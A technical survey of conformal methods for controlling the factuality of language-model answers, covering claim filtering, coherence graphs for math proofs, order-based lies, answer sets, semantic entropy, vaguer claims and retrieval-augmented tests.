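All these figures depend on Mohri and Hashimoto's own judgement of what their Google searches found. They finished labelling before they ran any experiments, so the filter's results couldn't influence the labels. For steps in an algebra problem, where a search engine is little help, they presumably relied on their own mathematics. The paper gives no rate of agreement between annotators.

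Their labelling rules counted unverifiable claims as failures, which could only lower the baseline, and subjective claims as entailed, which could only raise it. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) is stricter. It sorts claims into supported, irrelevant, unverifiable and non-factual, and counts only the supported ones as factual.

Accepting subjective claims has a practical advantage. One Natural Questions query asks for Spain's most famous soccer team, and GPT-4 answered Real Madrid and Barcelona. If fame is a matter of opinion, a rule that rejects every subjective claim would reject any direct answer to this question.

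### Allowing some false claims

Requiring every claim to hold is demanding, so Mohri and Hashimoto also offer a partial guarantee. The user chooses a fraction a, and the system ensures that

P(at least a fraction a of the kept claims are supported) ≥ 1 − α

Only the calibration score changes. It is now the lowest threshold at and above which the share of supported claims is at least a. Setting a = 1 restores the full guarantee.

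The Harrison biography shows why this can help less than expected. With a = 0.6, the whole answer passes, because three of its five claims are supported and every shorter version does at least as well. With a = 0.7, four claims would be acceptable, since three are supported. But raising the threshold slightly removes the true album title, and then only two of the remaining three claims are supported (67%), which is too low. The score therefore stays at 0.6, just as under the full guarantee. Because deleting a true claim can lower the supported share, the partial guarantee has a lower bound but no matching upper bound.

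In the experiment, the researchers set a to 0.7 for biographies, 0.9 for Natural Questions and 0.8 for MATH. The filter removed fewer claims than before, but they describe the gains as small. Arithmetic may explain part of this. With a = 0.9, an answer can contain a false claim only if it keeps at least ten claims, and many answers to Natural Questions are far shorter. The minimum is five claims with a = 0.8 and four with a = 0.7.

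The partial guarantee applies to the list of claims and not to the merged answer, because "70% factual" is defined only once a text has been split into claims, and there is no agreed way to split it. Mohri and Hashimoto suggest showing users the claims alongside the answer. Padding an answer with trivial claims such as "Donovan Mitchell is a person" can make it acceptable under the partial guarantee even if it contains a false claim. Padding doesn't help under the full guarantee, which allows no false claims.

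## Coherent factuality: answers whose claims depend on each other

Mohri and Hashimoto's filter judges claims separately, on the assumption that an answer is correct exactly when each of its claims is. This works badly for mathematics. One problem in the MATH dataset asks for the sum of the possible values of x if (2x + 5)(x − 3) = 14. GPT-4's solution included these steps:

1. The left side expands, giving 2x² − 6x + 5x − 15 = 14.
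2. The expanded equation simplifies to 2x² − x − 29 = 0.
3. Vieta's formulas, which relate the roots of an equation to its coefficients, give the sum of the roots.
4. The sum is 1/2.

All four steps are correct, but the filter deleted the first, which expanded the equation. The answer now starts by referring to "the expanded equation" without showing the expansion. Most readers could work out the missing step. The omission is more serious in a solution about compound interest, where the filter deleted the formula but kept the step that substitutes numbers into it.

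Both cases come from *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025), in which Maxon Rubin-Toles and colleagues propose a stricter definition. An answer with claims y₁, …, yₙ, in that order, is *coherently factual* if

for every i, yᵢ is deducible from y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁, the question x and the reference y*

Order now matters, so a solution that uses a variable before defining it fails even if every line is true. Cutting off the end of a coherent answer leaves a coherent answer, but cutting a step from the middle may not. The definition doesn't require relevance, so a series of correct but irrelevant deductions passes.

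### A reference that changes with the question

Strict entailment is almost useless for judging proofs. A theorem is true in every possible world, so any reference strictly entails it, and a bare final answer passes as easily as a full derivation. Requiring a deduction fixes this only if the reference doesn't already contain the conclusion. A model may normally assume that √2 is irrational, but if the question asks for a proof of that fact and the reference contains it, the single line "√2 is irrational" would count as coherently factual. Rubin-Toles and colleagues therefore let the reference vary with the question. Someone then has to decide what to exclude from the reference for each question. For √2, the exclusions should presumably include the more general theorem that the square root of a whole number is either whole or irrational.

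The usual proof that √2 is irrational also contains claims that no reference could support separately, because they involve numbers defined only within the proof. It supposes that √2 = p/q, derives p² = 2q² and concludes that p² is even. Hittesdorf, Salzetta and Cheng (2026), in *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality*, note that "p² is even" is valid only if the answer keeps "p² = 2q²".

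### What "deducible" leaves open

Rubin-Toles and colleagues deliberately leave "deducible" undefined, because a step that is obvious to a mathematician may not be obvious to a schoolchild. Even the shortened algebra solution is coherent by a mathematician's standard, since step 2 follows from the question by multiplying out two brackets. The guarantee therefore depends on what the annotators find obvious. Two systems with the same 90% coherence guarantee may leave gaps of very different sizes between steps, and a threshold set by mathematicians may produce answers that a pupil can't follow.

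Some later systems try to make the test exact. *VeriCoT* (2025) describes a method that translates each reasoning step into a logical formula and uses a solver, a program that checks whether one formula follows from others. If a step doesn't follow from the earlier ones, the method looks for extra premises in the source text or in common sense, and labels the step "ungrounded" if it finds none that are enough. The method in *LogicTrack* (2026) runs a similar check while the model is still writing, and makes the model state its background assumptions. The √2 problem remains, because a solver can't check whether the translation was accurate or which assumptions were fair.

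### Deducibility graphs

Rubin-Toles and colleagues draw a *deducibility graph* to filter answers without leaving gaps. Each claim is a point, with arrows to the claims that rely on it. A claim's *ancestors* are all the claims that lead to it along the arrows. The graph of the algebra solution is a chain, 1 → 2 → 3 → 4.

An ideal graph would also have a single point for the reference and the question, with a path from it to every claim that follows from them. The system could then return those claims without using statistics. Nobody has such a graph for a new question, so GPT-4o draws an approximate one that shows which claims depend on which others, but not which claims are true. Unnecessary arrows do less harm than missing ones. The approach assumes that a deducible claim stays deducible when the answer gains more correct claims. This monotonicity assumption is safe in mathematics but not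 in everyday inference.

The filter gives each claim a risk score, which is high if the claim rarely recurs when GPT-4 answers again. It keeps the claims whose scores are at or below a threshold, then deletes any that depend on a deleted claim. If the four algebra steps have risks of 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.3, and the threshold is 0.4, Mohri and Hashimoto's filter would delete only step 1. The graph filter would delete all four steps, because the other three depend on step 1.

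A variant called *descendant weighting* can prevent such losses by averaging a claim's own risk with the median risk of the claims that depend on it. Step 1 would then score (0.5 + 0.2) ÷ 2 = 0.35 and be kept, along with the other three steps. The reasoning is that if a model is confident about the later steps, the step they depend on is probably sound.

Graphs also help remove true claims that come from false ones, such as the correct but misleading statement that −7 and 7 add up to 0. GPT-4o tends to draw arrows between mistaken claims too, so deleting the original mistake also deletes the claims that depend on it.

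### What the guarantee needs

The threshold comes from the same conformal quantile as before, and the result has the same form:

P(the returned answer is coherently factual) ≥ 1 − α

This lower bound holds even if the graphs are bad, provided people judge the filtered answers directly during calibration. Bad graphs then only make the filter delete more claims. The matching upper bound requires good graphs and assumes every unfiltered answer contains an error.

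Judging every filtered version of every answer takes a lot of work, so Rubin-Toles and colleagues also used a simpler method, in which annotators decide whether each claim would be true if all its ancestors were. A version then passes if it keeps every ancestor of its claims and contains no failed claim. This method depends on the graph. If an arrow is missing, a version that omits a needed claim can pass, and the guarantee no longer ensures coherence as a reader would see it. The researchers therefore calibrated with these labels and tested with direct human judgements, and on MATH the results stayed within both bounds. All ten of the GPT-4o graphs they inspected met the requirements, but only four of ten by Llama 3.1 70B, an open model, did.

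### Results on mathematics

The experiment reused Mohri and Hashimoto's MATH problems and GPT-4's solutions. The graph filter reached 90% coherent factuality while keeping close to 80% of the claims, and 85% coherent factuality while keeping nearly 90% of the claims. The original filter missed its targets when annotators judged its answers for coherence. With a target error rate of 0.1, both filters left a correct final answer in 64% of their error-free outputs, so the stricter standard didn't lead to fewer correct final answers overall.

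Rubin-Toles and colleagues also gave the filtered solutions back to the model and asked it to complete them. They counted a completion as correct only if all its new claims and reasoning were correct.

| Target error rate | Errors before filtering | Errors after completing a coherent solution | Errors after completing an independently filtered one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 28% | 10% | 26% |
| 0.10 | 28% | 10.9% | 16.6% |
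| 0.15 | 28% | 14% | 18.8% |

Coherent fragments were better starting points at every level, but the gap is large only in the first row. If these figures come from the same 50 problems, that gap is about eight problems.

Gaps can also mislead a judge. When GPT-4o checked filtered solutions for mistakes, it falsely reported an error in 32% of the independently filtered solutions but only 17% of the coherent ones. The researchers left tests with human readers for future work.

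The 80% retention figure may not hold for other models. Hittesdorf and colleagues tested the graph filter on 202 MATH problems solved by GPT-5-mini. Solutions averaged 7.3 claims, and 81% of solutions were entirely correct. At a target error rate of 0.10, the filter kept only 3.33 claims per solution, so much of what it deleted must have been right. At a stricter target, it deleted all 12 claims of one correct solution. That solution used Vieta's formulas, which the model rarely used when it solved the problem again, so the key steps looked risky. Hittesdorf and colleagues then trained a scorer that also uses features such as a claim's position in the graph. It kept 5.99 claims per solution, and 89.6% of solutions were coherent, just below the 90% target.

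Rubin-Toles and colleagues also tried to draw graphs for FActScore's biographies, but found the graphs "nonsensical". Some contained cycles, in which a claim depends indirectly on itself. This is unsurprising, because a biography's claims mostly rest directly on the reference. For example, George Harrison's year of death doesn't depend on whether he played the guitar. An ideal graph would connect each claim to the reference and few claims to each other, so checking coherence would add little to judging each claim separately.

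### True claims about the wrong person

A biography can be false as a whole even when every claim in it has support. In *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, Chiang and Lee (2024) asked models to write about people who share a name, using passages retrieved from Wikipedia. Llama-13b-chat wrote that Dick Hanley was born in 1936 and died in 1970, combining a swimmer's birth year with the death year of a man known for American football. Each date has support on the page of one Dick Hanley or the other, so the biography could get a perfect FActScore.

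D-FActScore, a corrected version of FActScore, groups the claims that a reader would take to be about one person and checks each group against one person's page. In human ratings, Llama's score fell from 94.8% under FActScore to 78.4% under D-FActScore. The score of Tulu, another open model, fell from 91.9% to 83.2%, which put it ahead of Llama.

Splitting the answer into claims more carefully could also catch this error. "Dick Hanley died in 1970" is ambiguous, while "Dick Hanley, the swimmer, died in 1970" is unsupported. Better splitting could also catch false causal claims. Chiang and Lee give the example of a sentence saying that Tokyo has about 14 million people because Mount Fuji is Japan's highest mountain. Both facts are true, so the error is found only if the causal link is checked too.

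### MontageLie

The order in which an answer presents events can be as misleading as a false causal claim. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) gives the example of a woman called Amy. In the true story, Mike is violent towards her, they break up, and she later goes out with John. Putting the outing first suggests that it provoked the violence, and shifts the blame to Amy.

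MontageLie tests whether automatic checkers detect events told in the wrong order. It was built from 1,303 human-written summaries of books and television episodes. GPT-4o-mini split each summary into events in chronological order, and a program shuffled them. The degree of shuffling is the share of event pairs that are in the wrong order. For example, five events form ten pairs, so swapping two neighbours gives 0.1. Shuffled versions labelled "easy" have a degree of 0.80 to 0.90, and those labelled "extreme", which are the hardest to detect, have a degree of 0.05 to 0.15.

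The researchers then had GPT-4o-mini write a new story one event at a time, telling it that each event happened after the text so far. The resulting story is false, even though each event really occurred. They also had both the true summaries and the lies rewritten with devices such as flashbacks, so a checker has to work out when events happened rather than rely on sentence order.

The scores below are the chance, in percent, that a checker rates a true summary above a lie, so 50 is guesswork.

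| Checker | What it judges | Easy lies | Extreme lies | Average over four levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | Separate claims | 50.85 | 49.65 | 50.45 |
| AlignScore | Separate sentences | 56.51 | 56.30 | 56.63 |
| GPT-4o-mini | The whole text | 68.77 | 58.57 | 64.23 |
| DoveScore | Claims and their order | 69.06 | 57.87 | 65.25 |

FActScore's result follows almost directly from the design of the test. Even a perfect judge would accept every event, so a stronger one wouldn't help. The whole-text result could change, though, because GPT-4o-mini was a small model from 2024 and newer ones may do much better. The lies are also machine-made, so the test doesn't show how often models write such stories unprompted.

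Zheng and colleagues designed DoveScore for this problem. It separates events from lasting descriptions and multiplies the share of supported events by a score for their order. Subtle lies lose few points under this rule. Suppose a text has eight events and two descriptions, all supported, but two neighbouring events are swapped. Only one of the 28 event pairs is then in the wrong order, so the score is 0.8 × 27/28 + 0.2, or about 0.97, even though that swap alone may make the story a lie.

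### Misleading by omission

A text can mislead readers even when the reference entails all of it. Suppose an answer says a city approved a new stadium and a court blocked the plan a week later. A filter that gives the court ruling a lower confidence score might keep only the approval. The reference entails the remaining text under any of the definitions so far, but readers will think the stadium is going ahead.

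*The Deliberative Illusion* (2026) studies this in discussions between language models about news articles. It counts a set of true facts as misleading if they are likely to give readers a significantly incorrect understanding of the event, and notes that losing caveats or counterevidence can mislead readers even when many facts survive. *What's Left Unsaid?* (2026) reports a test with 6,000 news previews, in which open models often failed to compare the preview with the full story. Training helped, and a model with 8 billion parameters matched or beat one with 235 billion. Models thus seem able to learn to detect omissions, but this requires judging what readers will infer, which entailment doesn't cover.

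### When judging claims separately is sound

*SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, found that none of the work it covers gives a criterion for when splitting a claim preserves truth. For strict entailment, we can at least state a sufficient condition. Suppose an answer y splits into claims c₁, …, cₘ.

- If y entails every claim, a reference that fails to entail one of them can't entail y. Rejecting the answer is then right.
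- If the claims together entail y, a reference that entails each of them also entails y. Accepting the answer is then right.

FActScore fails on MontageLie because the claims it checks don't meet the second condition. A list of events doesn't entail the order in which the story puts them. Adding claims about the order would fix this, and for n events in sequence, n − 1 claims about neighbouring events are enough. Causes are harder to cover, since the story might present any event as the cause of any later one, often without a word such as "because".

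A biography that names its subject unambiguously and mostly lists facts should come close to meeting both conditions. So should a proof, if the only question is whether each line is true. But a proof can be missing half its lines and still contain only true statements, so checking whether it shows the reader why the conclusion holds requires judging the steps in order.

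## Answers given as explicit sets or made less specific

Deleting claims works poorly when an answer makes only one claim. If a model says that Lincoln was born in Louisville, Mohri and Hashimoto's filter can only keep the wrong town or return nothing. Researchers have tried sampling several answers and giving the user a list that should contain a correct one. They have also tried keeping a single answer but making it less specific, so that "Louisville" becomes "Kentucky".

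### Sampling until the list is good enough

Quach, Fisch and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Language Modeling*, build the list one answer at a time:

1. The language model writes a new answer to the prompt.
2. The system rejects the answer if its estimated quality is too low or if it is too similar to one already on the list. Otherwise the answer joins the list.
3. The system stops once its confidence in the whole list is high enough, or after 20 samples. Until then, it goes back to step 1.

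Quality, similarity and confidence each have a threshold. The quality score is the probability the model assigned to the answer's text, adjusted for length. Similarity is word overlap. Confidence in the list can be the score of its best answer or the sum of all the scores.

If every sample had the same independent chance p of being right, a list of k samples would contain a right answer with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. In Mohri and Hashimoto's experiment, about 25% of GPT-4's biographies were fully correct. At that rate, nine samples would be enough for a 90% guarantee, but the user would have to read nine biographies. The assumption doesn't hold in practice, because questions differ in difficulty and a model that has learned a wrong date tends to repeat it.

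Quach and colleagues therefore test combinations of thresholds on labelled prompts, using any yes-or-no test of whether an answer is acceptable. Their guarantee has two layers:

P( P(the list contains an acceptable answer | calibration set) ≥ 1 − α ) ≥ 1 − δ

The inner probability is the long-run success rate for one calibration set, and the outer probability is over the random draw of that set. With δ = 0.05, as in their experiments, at most 5% of calibration sets lead to a success rate below the target. Conformal factuality's guarantee, by contrast, holds only on average over calibration sets.

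This assurance requires a wider safety margin. With 100 labelled prompts and a target error rate of 0.2, a combination passes only if it fails on 13 prompts or fewer, because one with a true failure rate of 20% would have so few failures less than 5% of the time. To keep the overall risk at 5%, the system orders the combinations using separate data, tests them one by one and stops at the first that doesn't pass.

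The method met its targets on average for chest X-ray reports, news summaries and trivia questions. For trivia, scoring answers by their probability produced lists that were, on average, less than half as long as those made by taking a fixed number of samples. But the tests of acceptability were crude. Trivia answers had to match a stored answer exactly, and summaries needed enough words in common with a human summary. X-ray reports had to agree with a radiologist's report on 14 automatically assigned labels. These labels don't distinguish the left lung from the right, so one report passed even though it put scarring on the wrong side. That example also used a target error rate of 0.7, which requires only 30% of lists to contain an acceptable report.

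### Grouping answers that entail each other

*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) groups two answers together if each entails the other. The entailment judge is also given the question, since "Paris" is not a claim without it. Word overlap is a poor way to find duplicates because it can miss that "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" are the same answer, and can wrongly match "born in 1943" with "born in 1944".

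They then measure how widely the samples spread over the groups:

semantic entropy = −Σ P(c) ln P(c)

Here P(c) is the probability that an answer falls in group c, which the simplest version estimates as the group's share of the samples. Ten answers with the same meaning have an entropy of 0, ten split evenly between two meanings have 0.69, and ten with different meanings have 2.30. High entropy is a sign of what Farquhar and colleagues call *confabulation*, a wrong answer that changes arbitrarily when the model answers again.

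Across 30 combinations of models and datasets, a randomly chosen correct answer had lower semantic entropy than a randomly chosen incorrect one about 79% of the time on average. For entropy computed over exact wordings, the figure was 69%.

Mutual entailment treats a difference in detail as a difference in meaning. A model asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service sometimes said "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The method flagged this as a likely confabulation, even though the answers agree. Similarly, five answers of "Hodgenville, Kentucky" and five of "Kentucky" have the same entropy as five of "Kentucky" and five of "Illinois". Checking for entailment in one direction would distinguish the two sets of answers.

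Like frequency scoring, semantic entropy misses errors that a model makes every time. Grouping can remove duplicates from a list but can't supply a correct answer that the model never gave.

### When no sampled answer is correct

A threshold only selects from the answers a model has produced, so if all of them are wrong, the list cannot contain a correct one. When no combination of thresholds passes the test, Quach and colleagues' system returns "null" and gives no guarantee for the task. *Conformal Prediction Sets for Deep Generative Models via Reduction to Conformal Regression* (2025) describes a method that abstains only on inputs that seem to need more samples than the budget allows.

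Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen*, add an "Everything Else" label to some lists to stand for every answer the model didn't produce. A list with this label always covers the correct answer but gives the user almost no information, so they try to use the label as rarely as possible. To decide when to add it, they estimate how likely it is that the model hasn't yet produced the correct answer.

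In 2026, two papers made this limit their main subject. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees*, first work out which targets are possible. For n calibration questions, they define the *minimum risk level* as

α_min = (number of questions with no correct sample) ÷ (n + 1)

They then score every sample for reliability and choose the strictest threshold for which

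(number of lists with no correct answer + 1) ÷ (n + 1) ≤ α

Suppose a user samples 20 answers to each of 100 calibration questions, and 15 questions have no correct sample. The minimum risk level is 15/101, or about 0.149. A 10% error target cannot be met, because even lists of all 20 samples would include a correct answer for only 85 questions. With a 20% target, the rule allows 19 failures, of which 15 are unavoidable. The threshold can therefore exclude the correct answer on at most four of the other 85 questions.

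No threshold qualifies for a 15% target, even though the theorem covers any target at or above α_min, which includes 0.15. The rule adds 1 to the number of failures, so the target must be at least 16/101, or about 0.158. This gap between the theorem and the rule is only 1/(n + 1), which is negligible for the 2,000 calibration questions per dataset that Li and colleagues used.

Small calibration sets cause a more serious problem, because the minimum risk level is only an estimate. Suppose the true share of questions without a correct sample is 15%, and the user labels only 25 questions. About 9% of such sets will contain at most one of these questions. The rule will then accept a 10% target, although no threshold can get the long-run error rate below 15%.

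Li and colleagues tested five open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on six datasets, including medical and financial questions. Coverage generally missed its target when the allowed risk was below the minimum risk level, and otherwise met or closely tracked the target. Drawing more samples lowered this minimum level, with diminishing returns. They counted an answer as correct if a model rated it similar enough to the reference, so these results concern similarity rather than entailment.

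### The matchability ceiling

Azizi (2026), in *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation*, calls a question *matchable* if a fixed rule matches its reference answer to at least one group of sampled answers. If π is the share of matchable questions, then

coverage ≤ π

whatever the target. In the example with 15% of questions unmatchable, the ceiling is 85%. Calibrating only on matchable questions can guarantee 90% coverage among them, but over all questions this guarantees only 0.9 × 0.85, or 76.5%.

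Azizi had each model restate every question in five ways and answer each version ten times, giving 50 answers per question. The target was 90% coverage. The results for Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, were as follows.

| Dataset | Matchable questions | Coverage | Average groups listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigInst | 100% | 93.5% | 1.00 |
| TriviaQA | 81.1% | 81.1% | 1.82 |
| OpenNQ | 70.0% | 70.0% | 1.20 |
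| AmbigQA | 66.7% | 66.7% | 1.30 |
| PopQA | 53.3% | 53.3% | 1.74 |
| SimpleQA | 36.7% | 36.7% | 1.77 |

Coverage equalled the ceiling in 16 of the 18 combinations of three models and six datasets, and only two combinations reached 90%. The lists are short even though they draw on 50 answers, so most of the answers were repeats. A stronger model should have a higher ceiling, but the gain from size was modest in these tests. Across the six datasets, Qwen3-32B had a match for 66.0% of questions, compared with 61.1% for Qwen3-8B.

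One response is to offer a guarantee only for questions that look answerable. Azizi trained a classifier to predict from the question alone whether it would be matchable. If ρ is the share of the selected questions that turn out to be unmatchable, coverage among the selected questions satisfies

1 − α − ρ ≤ coverage ≤ 1 − ρ

With a 10% target and ρ = 0.15, coverage is between 75% and 85%. In the experiments, average coverage was 74% on the selected questions and 65% on all questions. Coverage was higher on the selected questions because they were easier, but it was still well below 90%.

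Adding an "Everything Else" label can reach the target, but it requires a good way to detect when the correct answer is missing. With perfect detection, the user in the 15% example could reach 90% by adding the label to 5% of lists. Azizi's best detector added it to 46% of lists, and the correct answer was missing from 57% of those. Noorani and colleagues' calibration method added it to 85% of lists. Their estimate depends on how much of the model's output is still unseen, which is little help when a model keeps giving the same wrong answer.

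### Describing the list with one vaguer claim

*Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (Jiang, Liu and Van Durme, 2025) replaces the list with a single sentence. It treats an imprecise claim as the set of possible answers for which the claim is true. A model asked for the largest US city might answer Los Angeles, New York or Chicago. "A coastal city" describes the first two and excludes Chicago. "I don't know" stands for the set of all possible answers.

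To build such claims, the researchers sample 100 answers, have a language model name the distinct ones and count how often each occurs. They start with the most common answer and gradually add others, favoring those closest in meaning because a set of unrelated answers would be hard to describe in one claim. If the most common answer to "When did Brexit happen?" is 2020, they add 2019 before 2016, even if 2016 is more common.

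GPT-4o then writes a claim for each set. The prompt presents the answers as the beliefs of someone who may be wrong, because a model that treats them as facts often ignores the false ones. In a check of 53 questions, a person picked the answers that fitted each claim. The picks included 91% of the answers the claim was meant to cover, but 19% of the picks were answers it was meant to exclude.

The threshold is how many of the 100 samples the claim has to cover. Jiang and colleagues calibrate it with the same kind of testing as Quach and colleagues, so the guarantee again limits the long-run error rate at a chosen confidence level. This testing doesn't require nested sets, so it remains valid even if GPT-4o writes a later claim that doesn't follow from an earlier one.

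A vague claim can be correct even if every sample is wrong, so the matchability ceiling doesn't apply to it. When asked where the singer Pepi Litman was born, the model said Kiev, which was wrong. "A major cultural and historical center in central or eastern Ukraine" was also wrong, but "a major cultural and historical center of Ukraine" was accepted as correct. That claim covers cities that the model may never have named, though the reader learns little from it.

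### What vagueness gains and costs

The researchers tested the method with Llama 3 8B on Natural Questions and on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions chosen because GPT-4 struggled with them. Accuracy rose steadily as the claims became vaguer and stayed close to the guaranteed minimum. On SimpleQA, the small model became more accurate than GPT-4o, which gets 38.2% of the questions right. GPT-4o had to give specific answers, so this doesn't mean that Llama knew more.

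The grader accepted any relevant claim consistent with the reference answer. This criterion is weaker than entailment because it also accepts neutral claims, which the reference neither supports nor contradicts, so part of the gain may come from those claims.

Jiang and colleagues measured informativeness by estimating how surprising each claim was given the question, much as Core weights claims. Informativeness fell steadily as the threshold rose. Prompting Llama to make its answers vaguer worked less well because the model quickly produced claims with little content.

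Because sampling 100 answers per question takes a lot of compute, they also fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on about 3,800 of the rewritten claims. Given a claim and a confidence level, from "guess" to "certain", the fine-tuned model rewrites the claim in one step. On claims from biographies, higher confidence levels led to higher FActScores, even after Core had filtered out trivial claims. Without fine-tuning, the model didn't follow the levels consistently. But the researchers set these levels using short questions, so the statistical guarantee doesn't carry over to biographies.

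Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, apply the idea throughout a long answer. Their system splits the answer into claims and writes a series of vaguer versions of each uncertain one, ending with no claim at all. It keeps the most specific version in which the model is confident enough, then merges the results. For example, Google's Bard chatbot wrongly said in 2023 that the James Webb telescope took the "very first pictures" of a planet outside the solar system. A filter that only deletes uncertain claims would remove the whole claim, while this method could replace it with the claim that the telescope has taken pictures of such planets.

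The two approaches, deleting claims and making them vaguer, were compared by plotting the share of unsupported claims against the information kept. The area under this curve, where smaller is better, was up to 35.61% smaller with vaguer claims than with deletion. Unlike conformal factuality, this measure gives partial credit.

### Lists, vaguer answers and shorter answers

| | List of samples | Vaguer answer | Shorter answer |
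|---|---|---|---|
| What the user sees | Several complete answers | One answer that covers several possibilities | One answer without the doubtful claims |
| What can fail | Every sample may be wrong, or the user may pick a wrong one | The claim may not describe its set, or may be too vague to use | True claims may disappear, and the rest may mislead |
| What an empty result means | The list has no correct answer, so it counts as a failure | The answer rules nothing out, so it counts as correct | The answer asserts nothing, so it counts as correct |

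An empty answer corresponds to a list with the "Everything Else" label, because it has the largest possible entailment set. An empty list is instead the smallest possible set and can't contain the truth.

Designs held to the same 90% guarantee can therefore behave very differently. If a model can't answer 15% of questions, a filter can still meet the target by returning nothing for some of them, while a plain list can't meet it at all. A fair comparison also has to include how often each design gives the user nothing to act on.

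A list suits a user who can recognise the right answer, such as a radiologist choosing between draft reports with the X-ray at hand. Someone who asked because they didn't know the answer can't check the list this way, so a vaguer claim that is true would usually serve them better.

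## Conformal filtering tested with retrieved documents and changed inputs

Mohri and Hashimoto tested their filter on answers that GPT-4 wrote from memory. Many systems now look up documents first and put them in the prompt, which is called *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG). In March 2026, Chen and colleagues tested the filter in this setting, including cases where the new answers differed from the ones used for calibration. The filter often missed its target in those cases. When the new answers resembled the calibration answers, it could meet the target, but at strict targets it often did so by returning nothing.

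### Giving the model the reference

Chen and colleagues assume a perfect search step, so the model always receives a document that contains the answer or enough information to derive it. For biographies of 601 people from FActScore's data, the document is the person's Wikipedia page. For Natural Questions, it is the long passage that annotators marked as the answer. For MATH, it is a summary of the necessary definitions and theorems, written by gpt-5-nano, a small OpenAI model.

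The tests covered 13 open models from four families (Qwen3, Llama 3, SmolLM2 and gpt-oss), with 135 million to 117 billion parameters. Giving models the document improved their answers across datasets and model sizes. On biographies of lesser-known people, Qwen3-4B with the Wikipedia page did about as well as Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1.

The filter works as before. Gpt-5-nano splits the answers into claims and merges those that survive filtering. It also labels which claims count as supported. To check these labels, two graduate students judged 200 biography claims. Gpt-5-nano's labels matched theirs on 76.5% and 77.0% of claims, while the students agreed with each other on only 73.0%, compared with at least 88% for FActScore's annotators. Gpt-5-nano's labels are therefore about as good as those of one of these students, but many labels would change if another student assigned them.

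For biographies, gpt-5-nano labels a claim using only the question, the Wikipedia page and the claim, all of which are available when a user asks. A system could therefore have gpt-5-nano check every claim and delete the ones it rejects, and by the study's own standard all the resulting answers would be correct. Calibrating a different scorer against these labels makes sense mainly if that scorer is cheaper to run. Calibration would be more valuable if the labels came from careful human annotators, because a system can't consult them for each new answer.

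### Measuring what the filter leaves

The usual measure, which Chen and colleagues call *empirical factuality*, is the share of filtered answers with no unsupported claim. Empty answers count as successes. They add several measures that don't reward empty answers:

- The *non-empty rate* is the share of answers that keep at least one claim.
- *Non-vacuous empirical factuality* is the share of non-empty answers with no unsupported claim.
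- *Sufficient correctness* is the share of answers with enough correct information to answer the question.
- *Conditional sufficient correctness* considers only answers that had enough information before filtering, so it doesn't blame the filter for the model's omissions.

The first two determine empirical factuality:

empirical factuality = (1 − non-empty rate) + non-empty rate × non-vacuous factuality

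A filter that empties 95% of answers therefore meets a 95% target even if everything it returns is wrong.

Answers that are true but don't answer the question fail on sufficient correctness. If someone asks when George Harrison's first solo album came out and the filter leaves only "Harrison was a musician", the answer is non-empty and supported but insufficient. The measure works better for questions like this than for requests for biographies, because the judge has no list of what a biography must contain.

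### How empty answers inflate the success rate

Every scorer that Chen and colleagues tried on biographies kept few of the true claims at high targets. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, by Muhammad Aimal Rehman and Chi-Kuang Yeh, shows how much keeping so few claims can distort the success rate. In *multi-hop* retrieval, the system searches repeatedly, using what it has found to write the next query. Rehman and Yeh allowed up to three searches and tested Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o-mini on 60 questions from each of three datasets. They used the original guarantee, which is averaged over questions.

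Without filtering, 56% to 76% of answers were fully supported, depending on the model and dataset. Filtering with a 95% target raised this to between 95.8% and 97.2%, but it kept only 4% to 31% of the claims and left 49% to 90% of answers empty. The table shows the results for GPT-4o-mini on two datasets.

| Target | Natural Questions: non-empty | Natural Questions: non-empty answers fully supported | TriviaQA: non-empty | TriviaQA: non-empty answers fully supported |
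|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 64.6% | 70.3% | 92.6% | 80.7% |
| 85% | 46.4% | 74.3% | 84.9% | 86.4% |
| 90% | 32.0% | 73.9% | 78.0% | 89.5% |
| 95% | 9.7% | 71.7% | 48.4% | 95.1% |

A stricter target made the surviving answers more reliable on TriviaQA, but hardly did so on Natural Questions. There, raising the target from 80% to 95% emptied most of the remaining answers, while the reliability of the rest stayed close to 70%. The overall success rate at the 95% target was still 96.4%.

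The 71.7% may even be too high. An overall rate of 96.4% means that 3.6% of all answers failed, and every failure must be among the 9.7% that were non-empty. So 37% of the non-empty answers failed, and only 63% were fully supported. The 71.7% is probably higher because the paper averages the rate over 100 random splits of the data, some with very few non-empty answers.

The small calibration sets explain some of the lost content. With 30 calibration questions and a 95% target, the threshold is the highest of the 30 calibration scores, because 31 × 0.95 = 29.45, which rounds up to 30. A single false claim with a high confidence score in the calibration set can therefore leave most new answers empty. A larger calibration set would probably preserve more content.

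The scoring method is also weak. It multiplies a document's similarity to the question by its similarity to the claim, and takes the highest product over all retrieved documents. This measures whether a claim is on topic rather than whether it is true. For example, "Harrison died in 2002" should be about as similar to his Wikipedia page as "Harrison died in 2001".

### Small entailment models as scorers

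Chen and colleagues compared two ways of scoring claims. A language model read the document and rated its confidence in each claim, or a much smaller entailment model estimated whether the document supported it. On biographies, a DeBERTa-based entailment model with 184 million parameters matched or beat the language models. On MATH, the language models kept more of the true claims and left fewer answers empty, perhaps because a solution step often has to be worked out from the reference.

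Larger language models weren't reliably better scorers. Scoring improved with size in the Llama family, got worse in Qwen3 and showed no pattern in SmolLM2. Asking for a number worked better than asking for true or false, and averaging several ratings also helped. Asking the model to reason first didn't consistently help.

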